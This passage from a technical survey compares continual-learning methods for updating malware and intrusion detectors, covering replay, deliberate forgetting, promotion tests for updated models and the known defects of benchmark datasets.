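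On new EMBER families, FreeMOCA averaged 66.3%, compared with 22.9% for plain fine-tuning, 64.1% for the best of eleven other methods, and 88.5% for training on everything. On Android families, it reached 66.1%, compared with 26.5% for fine-tuning, 62.2% for the best other method, and 86.1% for training on everything. Its measured forgetting on EMBER was 0.6 percentage points, so most of the remaining errors must come from families it never learned well. In monthly EMBER detection, its gain over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the blending formula.

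FreeMOCA took 49 seconds for one pass through the training data, compared with 679 for a method that stores old samples and 3,804 for MalCL, which generates them. It stores a single 16 MB copy of the old model. But Asadi and colleagues did not compare it with MADAR or plain random replay. In the MADAR experiments, which used the same number of EMBER families and the same schedule but a different network, 100 replayed samples gave 66.4% and 1,000 random ones gave 75.4%. A thousand feature vectors take up about 10 MB, less than FreeMOCA's copy of the model, so the main reasons to choose FreeMOCA are a ban on storing old samples or a shortage of computing time.

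### Matching the method to the limits

| Main limit | Reasonable choice | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Retrain on all the data | Training time grows with every update |
| Training time, with ample storage | Replay a random 10–20% of the old data | Somewhat lower accuracy than full retraining |
| Storage, for a benign-or-malicious detector | A random buffer of several thousand samples | Few examples of rare families |
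| Storage, for a family classifier | A buffer with equal space for each family | Needs family labels |
| No old samples allowed | RETROFIT, or distillation with extra weight on correct outputs | Less evidence, and possible loss of recall |
| No old samples and little computing time | Blend old and new weights | New families learned poorly |

How much replay helps depends heavily on the size of the buffer. When Ghiani and colleagues stored only 200 apps, F1 rose from 84.5% to 84.6% on one Android dataset and from 88.8% to 89.2% on another. Some attacks also remain hard to recognise with replay. In tests by Banerjee and colleagues, it reached an F1 of 0.97 for flooding attacks but only 0.64 for blackhole and 0.63 for worst-parent attacks.

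A ban on old samples may cover more than the original files. Feature vectors can contain web addresses or other identifying strings, and a generator may reproduce details of its training data, so an operator should check whether the rules allow either. The ban also rules out a retention test set, so an operator who relies on RETROFIT or blended weights may be unable to check whether the detector still recognises old attacks, unless someone allowed to hold the samples runs the test.

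## When is it better to discard old data?

The methods in the previous section try to preserve what a detector has learned. Some researchers argue that deliberately forgetting part of it helps the detector adapt better.

### How old samples can do harm

A detector can learn an association from old samples that no longer holds. Suppose a company's technicians used a remote-access tool until last year, and the training data contain 95 of their sessions, correctly labelled benign. The technicians have since switched tools, and only attackers now use the old one. Analysts find five of the attackers' sessions and label them malicious. If all 100 sessions have the same features, a detector trained on them estimates a 5% chance that the next one is malicious, although every current session is. Without the 95 old sessions, it would estimate 100%.

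Old samples also take up space. A buffer that keeps a uniform random sample of the whole stream takes in new data more and more slowly. After a million flows, a buffer with room for 10,000 admits only about 100 of the next 10,000, even if the traffic has changed completely.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes three common ways to forget after a drift alarm: train only on a sliding window of recent data, keep only the most representative samples, or keep everything but give new data more weight. With a neural network, a sliding window usually means retraining each time the window moves. In *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift* (2026), Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues instead remove the influence of outdated samples from the existing model, then train it on the new ones. On image streams, this was competitive with retraining and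 needed less computation.

### How SSF chooses what to forget

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, apply deliberate forgetting to network traffic. Their method, SSF, trains a detector on a fixed-size buffer of flows and processes each new unlabelled batch as follows:

1. Compute the detector's scores for the buffer and the new batch, and compare the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.
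2. Give each old flow a weight between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights until the histogram of old scores matches the new histogram as closely as possible. Old flows with a weight of at least 0.5 count as representative.
3. Weight the new flows in the same way, so that the representative old flows and the selected new ones together match the new histogram. The new flows thus fill in the part that has changed.
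4. If the test found no drift, replace k old flows with k new ones, where k is the number that analysts can label. If it found drift, remove every old flow that isn't representative (at least k in all) and add equally many new ones. Analysts label k of these, and the detector pseudo-labels the rest.
5. Fine-tune the detector on the buffer, with extra weight on the new flows. If there was no drift, use distillation to limit forgetting.

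The measure of how well the histograms match is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for histograms is

KL = Σ p · ln(p/q), summed over the bins,

where p is the share of new flows in a bin and q is the share of selected flows.

Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 flows, with 500 in score range A, 300 in B and 200 in C. In the new batch, 50% of flows fall in A, 30% in B, none in C and 20% in a new range D. SSF keeps the 800 flows in A and B, removes the 200 in C and adds 200 from D. If analysts can label 50 of the added flows, the other 150 get pseudo-labels.

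This procedure can't detect whether an old label is out of date. Zhang and colleagues use the detector's scores to track changes in P(Y|X), but as with other label-free monitors, the scores can't reveal such changes. In the remote-access example, the old benign sessions have the same scores as the new malicious ones, so SSF has no basis for removing the old ones. It removes flows whose scores have become less common, which could include a rare attack absent from the latest batch.

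### Results with 1% true labels

Zhang and colleagues tested SSF on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, two older public datasets with known defects. The detector started with 20% of the training set, all labelled. The rest arrived in batches of 5,000 flows for NSL-KDD and 20,000 for UNSW-NB15. At each update, the detector received true labels for 1% of the batch, which is 50 flows for NSL-KDD and 200 for UNSW-NB15. The table shows percentages on the separate test sets, averaged over five runs.

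| Method | NSL-KDD: accuracy / precision / recall | UNSW-NB15: accuracy / precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 84.48 / 88.94 / 83.45 | 81.75 / 75.42 / 99.17 |
| Experience replay | 86.52 / 91.15 / 84.60 | 83.66 / 77.88 / 98.23 |
| A-GEM | 84.21 / 92.86 / 78.40 | 84.86 / 79.15 / 98.44 |
| LwF | 82.65 / 89.23 / 79.06 | 86.43 / 88.25 / 87.02 |
| EWC | 81.70 / 89.14 / 77.38 | 86.55 / 89.56 / 85.73 |
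| SSF | 90.50 / 89.22 / 94.79 | 90.27 / 89.06 / 93.89 |
| SSF with randomly chosen new flows | 87.83 / 91.33 / 86.92 | 86.57 / 82.29 / 96.39 |
| SSF without forgetting | 89.09 / 90.50 / 90.34 | 89.32 / 86.57 / 95.51 |
| SSF without distillation | 90.20 / 89.04 / 94.43 | 90.00 / 88.04 / 94.79 |

SSF had the highest accuracy on both datasets. On NSL-KDD, it reached nearly 90% accuracy with true labels for only 0.1% of the new flows, or five per update. Experience replay and A-GEM matched its accuracy on that dataset once analysts labelled more than about 2% of the new flows.

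Most of the gain came from how SSF chose new flows. Choosing them at random lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on NSL-KDD and 3.7 on UNSW-NB15, while turning off forgetting lowered it by 1.4 and 1.0. Turning off forgetting also stops SSF from adding pseudo-labelled flows, because it then replaces only as many flows as analysts can label. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of removing old flows from the benefit of adding many new ones. Adding pseudo-labelled flows also brings a risk of self-poisoning.

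### Fewer false alarms but more missed attacks

On UNSW-NB15, SSF was more accurate than the detector that never changed, but its recall was lower, at 93.89% compared with 99.17%. The published percentages imply that the test set contained about 45,300 attacks and 37,000 benign flows. SSF cut false alarms from about 14,650 to 5,230 but raised missed attacks from about 380 to 2,770. Part of both changes came from forgetting, which removed about 1,500 false alarms and added about 730 misses compared with SSF without forgetting. On NSL-KDD, by contrast, forgetting raised recall by more than four points.

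The value of SSF's trade-off on UNSW-NB15 depends on how common attacks are. In the test set, SSF avoided about four false alarms for each additional missed attack. If attacks made up 1% of traffic and the error rates stayed the same, it would avoid about 480 per additional missed attack. But SSF would still flag 14% of benign flows, far too many for most operators. The paper reports only one threshold per method, so the static detector might have achieved a similar trade-off with a higher threshold.

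### Does the detector still recognise earlier attacks?

The SSF tests can't answer this question. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove an attack from the stream and bring it back later, and they gave one score for the whole test set, with no separate results for attacks that the detector learned early. Results for early and late attacks can differ widely. In *QCL-IDS* (2026), for example, a detector with plain replay scored 0.945 on the latest group of UNSW-NB15 attacks but only 0.547 on the earliest.

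*CITADEL* (Li, Gungor and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a detector using SSF's buffer updates retained its performance on earlier data. Each of six datasets was divided into five groups of similar flows, and the detector was trained on one group after another. Backward transfer, measured with the area under the precision–recall curve, was −0.34 on CIC-IDS 2017 and −0.12 on CIC-IDS 2018, which indicates substantial forgetting. It was between 0 and 0.05 on the other four datasets, including UNSW-NB15. Each group appeared only once in training, which probably caused more forgetting than would occur in a stream where older traffic keeps returning.

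CITADEL combines SSF's selection with a buffer divided into levels. It assigns new data to a level based on how much they differ from the stored data. Each level has its own share of the space, so one large shift can't push out everything else. On X-IIoTID, a dataset of traffic from industrial devices, this raised backward transfer from 0.04 to 0.14 and the average score from 0.49 to 0.66.

In *ACORN-IDS*, Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing (2026) compared SSF's selection with a random buffer of the same size. With SSF's selection, the model did better on future attacks but forgot considerably more of the past, which they attribute to a poor choice of what to remove. The original SSF trains on true attack labels, but neither of these experiments did, so they are only indirect evidence of how well SSF remembers attacks.

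### Storing old detectors

Old conditions may return, which researchers call recurring drift. An operator can store earlier detectors in a model pool and reactivate them when they fit the data again. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) notes that this saves much of the effort of retraining.

The difficulty is knowing which detector to reactivate. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) proposes ECPF, which trains a new classifier after each drift and compares its predictions with those of stored classifiers on new data. If one stored classifier agrees with the new one on 190 of 200 samples and the others agree on far fewer, the conditions it was trained on have probably returned, and ECPF reuses it. At the next drift, ECPF keeps either the reused classifier or the new one, whichever was more accurate.

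The new classifier needs labels to train on, so the pool can't help against the first samples of a returning attack. Running all the stored detectors at once would avoid this delay but raise more false alarms. If their errors were independent, seven detectors that each flag 1% of benign flows would together flag 6.8%.

Alotaibi and Maffeis (2024), in *Mateen*, use a pool of autoencoders that learn only normal traffic and flag flows they reconstruct badly. After every 50,000 flows, Mateen does the following:

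1. It checks for drift with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the reconstruction errors. If it finds any, analysts label 500 representative flows.
2. If the current model's F1 on those flows is below 99%, Mateen updates the pool. It retrains a long-lived model on all benign flows collected so far, and fine-tunes a temporary copy of that model on the new benign flows alone.
3. The model with the highest F1 on the labelled flows classifies the next batch.
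4. When the pool is full, Mateen reduces it to three models: the long-lived one, the newest temporary one, and a weighted average of the other temporary models that perform almost as well as the best of them. It deletes the rest.

The table compares Mateen with its long-lived model alone, which keeps all old data, and with OWAD, which replaces old samples. IDS17 is a version of CIC-IDS 2017 in which normal traffic changes gradually. In mKitsune, the change is severe because the detector trains on traffic from one set-up and is tested on others. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and benign traffic. AUC measures how well the detector's scores separate the two classes across all thresholds, and an AUC of 50 is no better than chance.

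| Method | IDS17: macro F1 / AUC | mKitsune: macro F1 / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 80.5 / 94.6 | 27.7 / 72.6 |
| All old data kept | 89.0 / 96.7 | 27.7 / 73.9 |
| Old samples replaced (OWAD) | 71.6 / 94.4 | 81.8 / 80.0 |
| Mateen | 88.5 / 96.8 | 87.4 / 94.8 |

Under gradual drift, keeping all the old data worked as well as the pool. Under severe drift it barely helped, because each batch added at most 500 new flows to about 413,000 old benign ones. OWAD showed the opposite pattern. Alotaibi and Maffeis conclude that OWAD discarded samples that were still useful on IDS17. But its AUC on that dataset was almost the same as the unchanged detector's, so a badly placed threshold may explain much of the drop in F1.

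Alotaibi and Maffeis tested recurring drift by alternating four batches from one Kitsune recording with two from another. Their method, Mateen, had a macro F1 of 89.6, against 82.9 for OWAD and 77.2 without updates. The paper's headline F1 scores are higher (94.5, 91.1 and 86.0) because they measure how well a detector recognises benign traffic. By that measure, a detector that flagged nothing on IDS17 would score 78.5.

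The recurring test doesn't show that reactivating old models caused the improvement. A pool of up to seven models scored only 0.14 points higher in headline F1 than a pool of three. Mateen also deletes models that do badly on the latest data, though those models may be the ones that would help when old conditions return. Since its models learn only from benign traffic, the test is more about the return of normal conditions than the return of attacks.

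The paper gives no storage figures, but we can estimate them from its description of the network. An autoencoder for Kitsune's 115 features has about 34,000 weights and takes up 0.14 MB, so a pool of seven needs about 1 MB. The benign training data take up about 190 MB and keep growing. Pools of larger detectors need more space. Seven copies of the EMBER network from the previous section would take up about 90 MB, enough to store the features of 9,000 files.

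### What an operator can discard

If a model forgets normal behaviour that later returns, analysts soon notice the false alarms, but a forgotten attack can return unnoticed. Operators can therefore discard old benign samples fairly freely but need a stronger reason to discard old attack samples.

The best reason to discard benign samples is evidence from outside the detector that the behaviour has ended, such as an inventory showing that the company has removed a device or program. In the remote-access example, such a record would justify dropping the 95 old sessions even though their scores still occur. Absence from recent traffic is weaker evidence, because some legitimate activity, such as year-end accounting, happens only occasionally. If the behaviour continues but the buffer holds thousands of near-identical examples, the operator can delete some of them.

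An attack's absence from recent data is a poor reason to discard old samples of it. The attackers may have paused, or the detector may already be missing the attack. An attacker could even exploit a method like SSF by flooding the network with unusual traffic, which might set off the drift alarm and push old attacks out of the buffer. Reserving a fixed number of places in the buffer for each attack type prevents this. UNSW-NB15 has nine attack types, so 200 samples of each would take up 1,800 of SSF's roughly 35,000 places, or about 5%.

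A detector can keep such a reserve and still learn new patterns. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, a class-balanced replay buffer with a 10% budget kept both forgetting and intransigence (difficulty learning new tasks) near zero. But the stored labels have to be right. When the labels of all stored samples were flipped, overall performance collapsed even with a 1% buffer. Pseudo-labelled attacks therefore don't belong in the reserve until an analyst or another independent source has confirmed them.

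New benign software can also resemble an old attack. Deleting the attack's samples would reduce false alarms but leave the detector unable to recognise the attack, so the operator should first look for a feature that still separates the two. If the attack no longer works on any system in use, the operator can remove its samples from training. Archiving them is safer than deleting them, because an old system may come back into service.

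## How should an updated detector be tested before it replaces the old one?

A drift alarm is a reason to train an updated model (the challenger), but the challenger may not be better than the model now in service (the incumbent). The traffic may have changed in ways that don't affect the incumbent's performance, or the challenger may have been trained on too few samples.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined 250 alarms in simulated streams of network traffic. The strength of the alarm had almost no correlation with how much the challenger improved balanced accuracy over the next five windows of traffic (−0.01 to 0.05, depending on the dataset). The incumbent's accuracy in the five windows before the alarm correlated much more strongly with that improvement (−0.67 to −0.70), partly because an accurate incumbent leaves little room for improvement. Measuring the incumbent's accuracy requires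 true labels, which an alarm based on the inputs does not provide.

### Running both models on the same traffic

In shadow running, the updated detector classifies live traffic alongside the old one, but only the old one's verdicts take effect. The operator can see how many alarms the updated detector would raise and whether it is fast enough, without risking a missed attack.

Shadow running also makes labelling more efficient. When two models give different verdicts on a flow, exactly one of them is right, so only these flows affect which model has more correct verdicts. Suppose the models disagree on 1,000 of 1,000,000 flows. The challenger alone flags 600 of them, and the incumbent alone flags 400. Analysts check a random tenth of each group:

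| Flagged only by | Flows | Checked | Attacks found | Estimated attacks | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 600 | 60 | 6 | 60 | 540 |
| Incumbent | 400 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 380 |

The challenger would catch about 40 more attacks than the old detector and raise about 160 more false alarms. These estimates are rough, since finding two attacks among 40 flows is consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 68 lost attacks. A random sample of 100 flows from all the traffic would usually contain none on which the two detectors disagree.

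Without labels, disagreement between the old and new detectors shows how much the verdicts would change, but not whether they would improve. Shadow running, where the new detector classifies live traffic but its verdicts aren't acted on, can also give misleading results if the old detector blocks connections. The new one then never receives the rest of the traffic from those connections, which it might have classified differently.

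### A paired test on a labelled probe

The updated detector (the challenger) and the old one (the incumbent) both classify a probe, which is a small set of recent samples with true labels. The simplest rule, the point gate, deploys the challenger if its balanced accuracy on the probe is at least as high as the incumbent's. A strict gate also rejects ties. Both rules can accept a worse challenger by chance.

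McNemar's test calculates how easily luck could explain the result. It ignores samples that both models classify correctly or both get wrong. If n samples remain and the challenger is right on w of them, the one-sided p-value is

p = Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, summed over k = w to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. This is the probability of at least w wins if each model were equally likely to win each sample.

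Suppose the models differ in correctness on 9 of 32 flows. If the challenger is right on 7 of those 9, p = (36 + 9 + 1)/512 = 0.090. If it is right on 8, p = (9 + 1)/512 = 0.020. With a 5% limit, the operator would replace the incumbent in the second case but keep it in the first, even though the challenger's accuracy on the probe is 16 percentage points higher there. With fewer than five differing flows, the challenger could not pass even if it were right on all of them.

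The test therefore rejects many good challengers. If a challenger would be right on 70% of the flows where the two detectors disagree in the long run, it has only a 20% chance of being right on at least 8 of 9. With 50 such flows, its chance of passing would be about 86%.

A challenger can also pass a significance test while raising false alarms to an unacceptable level. Suppose the probe has 16 attacks and 16 benign flows. The challenger catches eight attacks that the incumbent missed but adds one false alarm, which gives p = 0.020. At the same rates, on 100,000 flows with 1,000 attacks, it would catch 500 more attacks and raise about 6,200 more false alarms. An operator should therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues would call a change safe in their experiments only if the data ruled out both a loss of more than 1 point in recall and a rise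 of more than 0.5 points in the false positive rate.

### What a small probe can miss

Sixteen benign flows are far too few to check such a limit. If the challenger flags none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 17% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). To rule out a rate above 1%, it would have to classify 299 benign flows without a false alarm.

Rare attacks are an even bigger problem because a small probe often contains none. If one type makes up 1% of attacks, a probe with 16 attacks will miss it 85% of the time. If attacks of all types make up only 1% of flows, 72% of random 32-flow probes will contain no attacks at all. In a test by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues, a 32-flow probe protected against harmful updates when 5% of flows were attacks, but not when 1% were.

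A balanced probe avoids this but requires more checks. If 1% of traffic is attacks, finding 16 of them by random inspection takes about 1,600 checks. In a simulation, inspecting alerts first reduced the number of checks needed per attack by a factor of five to eight. A probe filled this way would favour attacks that the old detector already catches, so the simulation used a separate random sample to compare the detectors.

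A probe also covers only past traffic. In one set of simulated runs, 23% of the updates that passed the point gate later did worse than the old detector. An updated detector should have to pass both the probe and the retention test set described earlier, which covers old attacks missing from recent traffic. Neither test covers attacks that nobody has seen yet.

### Staged release and rollback

An operator can limit the damage from an undetected fault by first deploying the challenger on a small part of the network. If no problems appear at this stage, that is good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed attacks. Suppose the stage covers 1% of a network with a million flows a day. If the challenger doubles the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, it will produce about 200 false alarms on the first day instead of 100, which is easy to notice. But if it misses an attack that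 occurs five times a day across the whole network, that attack will appear in the test portion only once every 20 days on average, and the operator might then wait weeks more for the label.

Running the old detector in shadow after the release helps with both problems. Analysts can check samples that only the old detector flags, and the operator can switch back at once. The stored version has to include the feature processing and alarm threshold as well as the weights, since the old weights may give meaningless scores on features that the new version scales differently.

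### When did replacing the detector help?

Most of the evidence on promotion tests comes from a September 2026 study by Fernández-Barrios and colleagues. They used port scans from CICIDS2017, reconnaissance attacks from UNSW-NB15 and scanning attacks from ToN-IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. For each dataset, they built streams of 100 windows. Each window contained 128 flows, half of them attacks. The share of flows from the new conditions rose from 0% to 100% over the first 80 windows. In a control without drift, challengers arrived at random times.

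The detector was a support vector machine, which classifies a flow by its similarity to training examples. The incumbent was trained on 2,000 flows per class. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, from replacing the incumbent with every challenger rather than never updating. Each pair of rows used the same streams, and each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Test | Challenger | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
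|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, 512 flows per class | Incumbent's preprocessing | +6.31 | +1.39 | −4.95 |
| | Own preprocessing | +7.21 | +2.55 | +1.03 |
| No drift, own preprocessing | 512 flows per class | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| | 2,000 flows per class | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Drift, own preprocessing, duplicates kept apart | 512 flows per class | +6.57 | +2.23 | +0.68 |
| | 2,000 flows per class | +7.10 | +3.90 | +1.06 |

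Preprocessing, which put the features on a common scale and compressed them to eight numbers, made the difference between harm and benefit on ToN-IoT. Suppose a feature averaged 100 in the old traffic, with a standard deviation of 10, and two new flows have values of 200 and 300. On the old scale they are 10 units apart, so a model based on similarity treats them as unrelated. If the new traffic has a standard deviation of 50, they are only 2 units apart on its own scale. Reusing the incumbent's scale therefore put the challengers at a disadvantage. The average loss was 4.95 points, but losses varied widely between runs. The median run lost 2.4 points, while seven of the 30 lost more than ten.

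Training-set size explained most of the remaining harm. Without drift, a challenger with a quarter as much training data as the incumbent was slightly worse on every dataset, and the deficit vanished when the two had equal amounts. This is expected, because the larger challenger was practically a second copy of the incumbent. The test with drift is more informative. Raising the challenger's data from 512 to 2,000 flows per class improved balanced accuracy by 0.53 points on CICIDS2017, 1.67 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.38 on ToN-IoT. The ToN-IoT gain is below the 0.5 points that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect that matters.

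Those three figures come from a repeat of the experiment. In the first version, identical flows could appear in both the training and the evaluation data, and the gains were 0.82, 1.66 and 1.00. The repeat also used new random streams, so the change in gains can't be attributed to the duplicates alone. The gains came mainly from fewer false alarms. On UNSW-NB15, for example, the false positive rate fell from 31.2% to 27.5%, while recall fell slightly, from 97.9% to 97.5%. A detector that flags more than a quarter of benign flows is unusable in practice, so these results concern only the method of updating.

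### When was a probe worth its labels?

Testing on a probe helped when the challenger had less training data than the old detector. With 512 flows per class and no drift, deploying every challenger lowered performance on CICIDS2017 by 1.70 points, while the strict gate with 32 labels reduced the loss to 0.03. Training the challenger on 2,000 flows per class also removed the loss, but required 2,976 more labels per update. With equal training data, neither gate improved the average result, and the strict gate slightly reduced performance on UNSW-NB15 under drift. A gate may still stop an occasional bad update that doesn't show up in the average.

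Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also compared the gates with other policies, two of which estimate accuracy without new labels. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts how many predictions exceed a confidence threshold calibrated on older labelled data, and difference of confidences (DoC) uses the change in average confidence. The table shows gains in balanced accuracy over never updating, in percentage points, under drift with 2,000 training flows per class.

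| Policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy every challenger | +9.44 | +4.06 | +2.50 |
| Point gate, 32 labels | +9.53 | +4.05 | +2.70 |
| Strict gate, 32 labels | +9.28 | +3.83 | +2.28 |
| ATC | +8.80 | +3.84 | +2.60 |
| DoC | +6.85 | +3.47 | +2.71 |
| Combine the models' scores | +9.35 | +3.64 | +2.26 |
| Retrain on half old, half new data | +8.55 | +1.99 | +1.28 |
| Retrain after a DDM alarm | +8.66 | +1.39 | +0.69 |
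| Retrain after an ADWIN alarm | +0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ADWIN did badly because it rarely raised an alarm. ADWIN and DDM both ran with standard settings and only eight labels per window, so tuning might improve them. No policy was best on every dataset, and the ranking changed when challengers had only 512 flows per class. This comparison allowed duplicates across training and evaluation data. A repeat without this overlap also had no overall winner, but some differences became too uncertain to interpret.

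### Commit, reject or defer

An operator who checks McNemar's p-value after every new label, and stops as soon as it falls below the significance threshold, will accept too many challengers that are no better than the incumbent. Sequential tests allow such repeated checks. One such test treats each label as a bet on the challenger. The stake starts at 1, rises by 50% when only the challenger is right, falls by 50% when only the incumbent is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the challenger is no better, the stake is not expected to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%.

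Six wins in a row would raise the stake to 11.4 and end the test. Eight wins and one loss would raise it to 12.8, which is also enough. Seven wins and two losses would raise it to only 4.3, so the operator would need more labels, unless the first six were all wins and the test had already ended.

The full rule of Fernández-Barrios and colleagues uses a more refined version of this idea. It calculates a range for the challenger's advantage on each class and averages the two ranges:

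- *Commit* if the whole average range is above zero.
- *Reject* if the whole average range is below zero.
- *Defer* otherwise, which means keeping the incumbent and collecting more labels in later windows, up to a set limit.

Suppose the advantage is between −0.02 and 0.10 on benign flows and between 0.05 and 0.30 on attacks. Averaging the limits gives a range of 0.015 to 0.20, which is entirely above zero, so the rule commits. If the lower limit for benign flows were −0.08, the averaged range would start at −0.015 and the rule would defer.

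The guarantee limits the probability of accepting a challenger that is no better than the current detector on the kind of traffic the probe represents, but not the probability that the challenger does worse on future traffic. It holds only if a challenger with no real advantage has no expected advantage on any new label, given the results so far. The researchers have not proved that a probe with a fixed number of flows from each class meets this condition. In their tests, the error rate exceeded the limit when successive probe flows were strongly related. The guarantee also does not hold if an attacker can manipulate the probe.

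The risk of accepting a bad update grows with each test. If ten updated detectors are no better than the old one, and each is tested independently with a 10% error limit, the chance of accepting at least one is up to 65%. The operator can divide a total error limit among all future updates, but each test then needs stronger evidence and more labels.

### Results on traffic in time order

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also ran 13 replays on flows in their original order. In all 13, deploying every challenger did at least as well as never updating. The table shows two of the replays, with gains in percentage points.

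| Replay | Incumbent's balanced accuracy | Deploy all | Point gate | Strict gate | Commit, reject or defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday to Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 | +0.9 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on the first 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 | +10.8 |

Careful testing mostly caused delay when the old detector had collapsed, because almost any replacement was better. The gates did slightly better than deploying every update when the old detector still worked fairly well. On UNSW-NB15, the strict gate replaced the model 2.5 times on average instead of 13, and the sequential rule used 1,634 labels per stream.

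Thirteen replays are too few to show that harm is rare. Even if they had come from 13 independent networks, seeing no harm would be compatible with a harm rate of up to 21%. They are not independent, because several reuse the same few days of traffic. ToN-IoT had the worst losses in the constructed streams, but it could not be replayed because it has no timestamps. A sensible policy is therefore to match the challenger's training data and preprocessing first, test carefully while the incumbent is working well, and replace a failing incumbent quickly, with a rollback prepared.

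### Errors in the test data

These results also depend on public datasets with serious defects. CICIDS2017 covers five days in July 2017 and uses simulated attacks, according to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024). If a detector trained on Wednesday's data fails on Friday's, the failure therefore largely reflects the organisers' schedule of attacks.

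*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, by Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, gives the most detailed account of the errors in CICIDS2017. The software that grouped packets into flows ended a connection at the first closing signal, although each side has to send one. The leftover packets became separate flows with the same label, and these fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The labelling also counted any flow between an attacker and a victim during the attack period as an attack, even if the connection failed and carried no data.

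Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows. The number of brute-force web attacks fell from 1,507 to 151, and botnet flows from 1,956 to 738. A random forest's F1 for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 to 0.99. On the old data, it had partly learned to recognise failed connections instead of botnet activity. Overall accuracy was 0.99 before and after the corrections, so checking it alone would have missed the problem. They also found that a faulty tool had made one denial-of-service attack ineffective, which relabelling can't fix.

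Other researchers have found more defects. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports duplicated and misordered packets and attacks not labeled as attacks. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) also lists incoherent timestamps, which could undermine a test that runs in time order. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) also examines errors in the dataset's 2018 successor.

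Even the corrected data contain many copies. If copies of a flow land in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorising it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a corrected release. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version. It also left only 104 web attacks and 11 flows from Heartbleed, an attack on encryption software. With 11 Heartbleed flows, each miss lowers the detection rate by about 9 points.

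NSL-KDD, which Zhang and colleagues used to test SSF, is a cleaned version of a dataset from 1999. According to *Hybrid Model For Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), 78% of the original training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates. Removing the duplicates makes the test fairer, but the traffic is still more than 25 years old. Success on NSL-KDD therefore shows that a method can adapt to a change between two sets of old data, but not that it can handle current traffic.

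The design of an experiment can make its results even more optimistic. Constructed streams usually mix old and new conditions smoothly, and none of those described above tested a change in P(Y|X) on its own. Some researchers also used later data to make decisions that an operator would have to make in advance. Alam and colleagues chose ADAPT's settings using labelled apps from after the training period, and Haque and colleagues built LAMDA's feature list from apps of all years.

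### Do newer malware benchmarks give a different picture?

EMBER2024 avoids several of these problems. Joyce and colleagues collected 50,500 files a week for 64 weeks, covering six file formats, and kept the last 12 weeks for testing. They removed near-duplicates within each week but not between weeks, so a test file can still closely resemble a training file. They also excluded files with ambiguous labels and made half of each week's files malicious, so a detector's precision on this test is higher than it would be in live use, where malware is rarer.

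The dataset's set of evasive malware shows how an ordinary test can favour the wrong model. On the regular Android test files, a classifier trained only on Android apps had a larger area under the precision–recall curve than one trained on all formats (0.988 against 0.974). On Android malware that every antivirus product had missed at first, the Android-only model scored 0.24 and the general model 0.76. The set contains only 256 of these apps, and on them the area under the ROC curve, which gives less weight to false alarms among the highest scores, still favoured the Android-only model (0.91 against 0.87). An operator choosing between the two would need to decide in advance which files and which measure matter most.

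Results can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, present AURORA, a framework for testing whether a detector and its confidence scores stay reliable over time. They tested ten Android detectors on Hypercube, which contains 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021, then gave them 400 new labels a month. Over the last 30 months, the best average F1 was only 43.5%, and every method lost 0.8 to 1.6 points a month.

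On three older datasets, the best F1 with 400 labels a month was between 84.5% and 92.9%, and performance improved or barely declined. Chen, Ding and Wagner's method scored 84.5% on one of these datasets but 39.1% on Hypercube. The tests differed in length and training procedure, and the version tested on Hypercube did not choose samples by pseudo-loss, so the gap isn't due to the apps alone. The labelling rules may also contribute. Hypercube counts an app as malicious if at least two antivirus products flag it, while the newer of Chen, Ding and Wagner's two datasets required more than 15, which excludes much of the malware that is hard to recognise.

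### Confidence needs its own test

A challenger with a higher F1 can still be worse at indicating which of its verdicts need checking. AURORA measures this by ranking predictions from most to least confident and calculating the error rate among the first one, the first two, and so on. The average of these rates is

AURC = (1/n) · Σ (errors among the j most confident predictions) / j, summed over j = 1 to n.

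With one error in four predictions, AURC is 0.06 if the wrong prediction has the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it has the highest. Subtracting the best possible AURC for the same predictions gives the excess AURC, which is 0 in the first case and 0.46 in the second.

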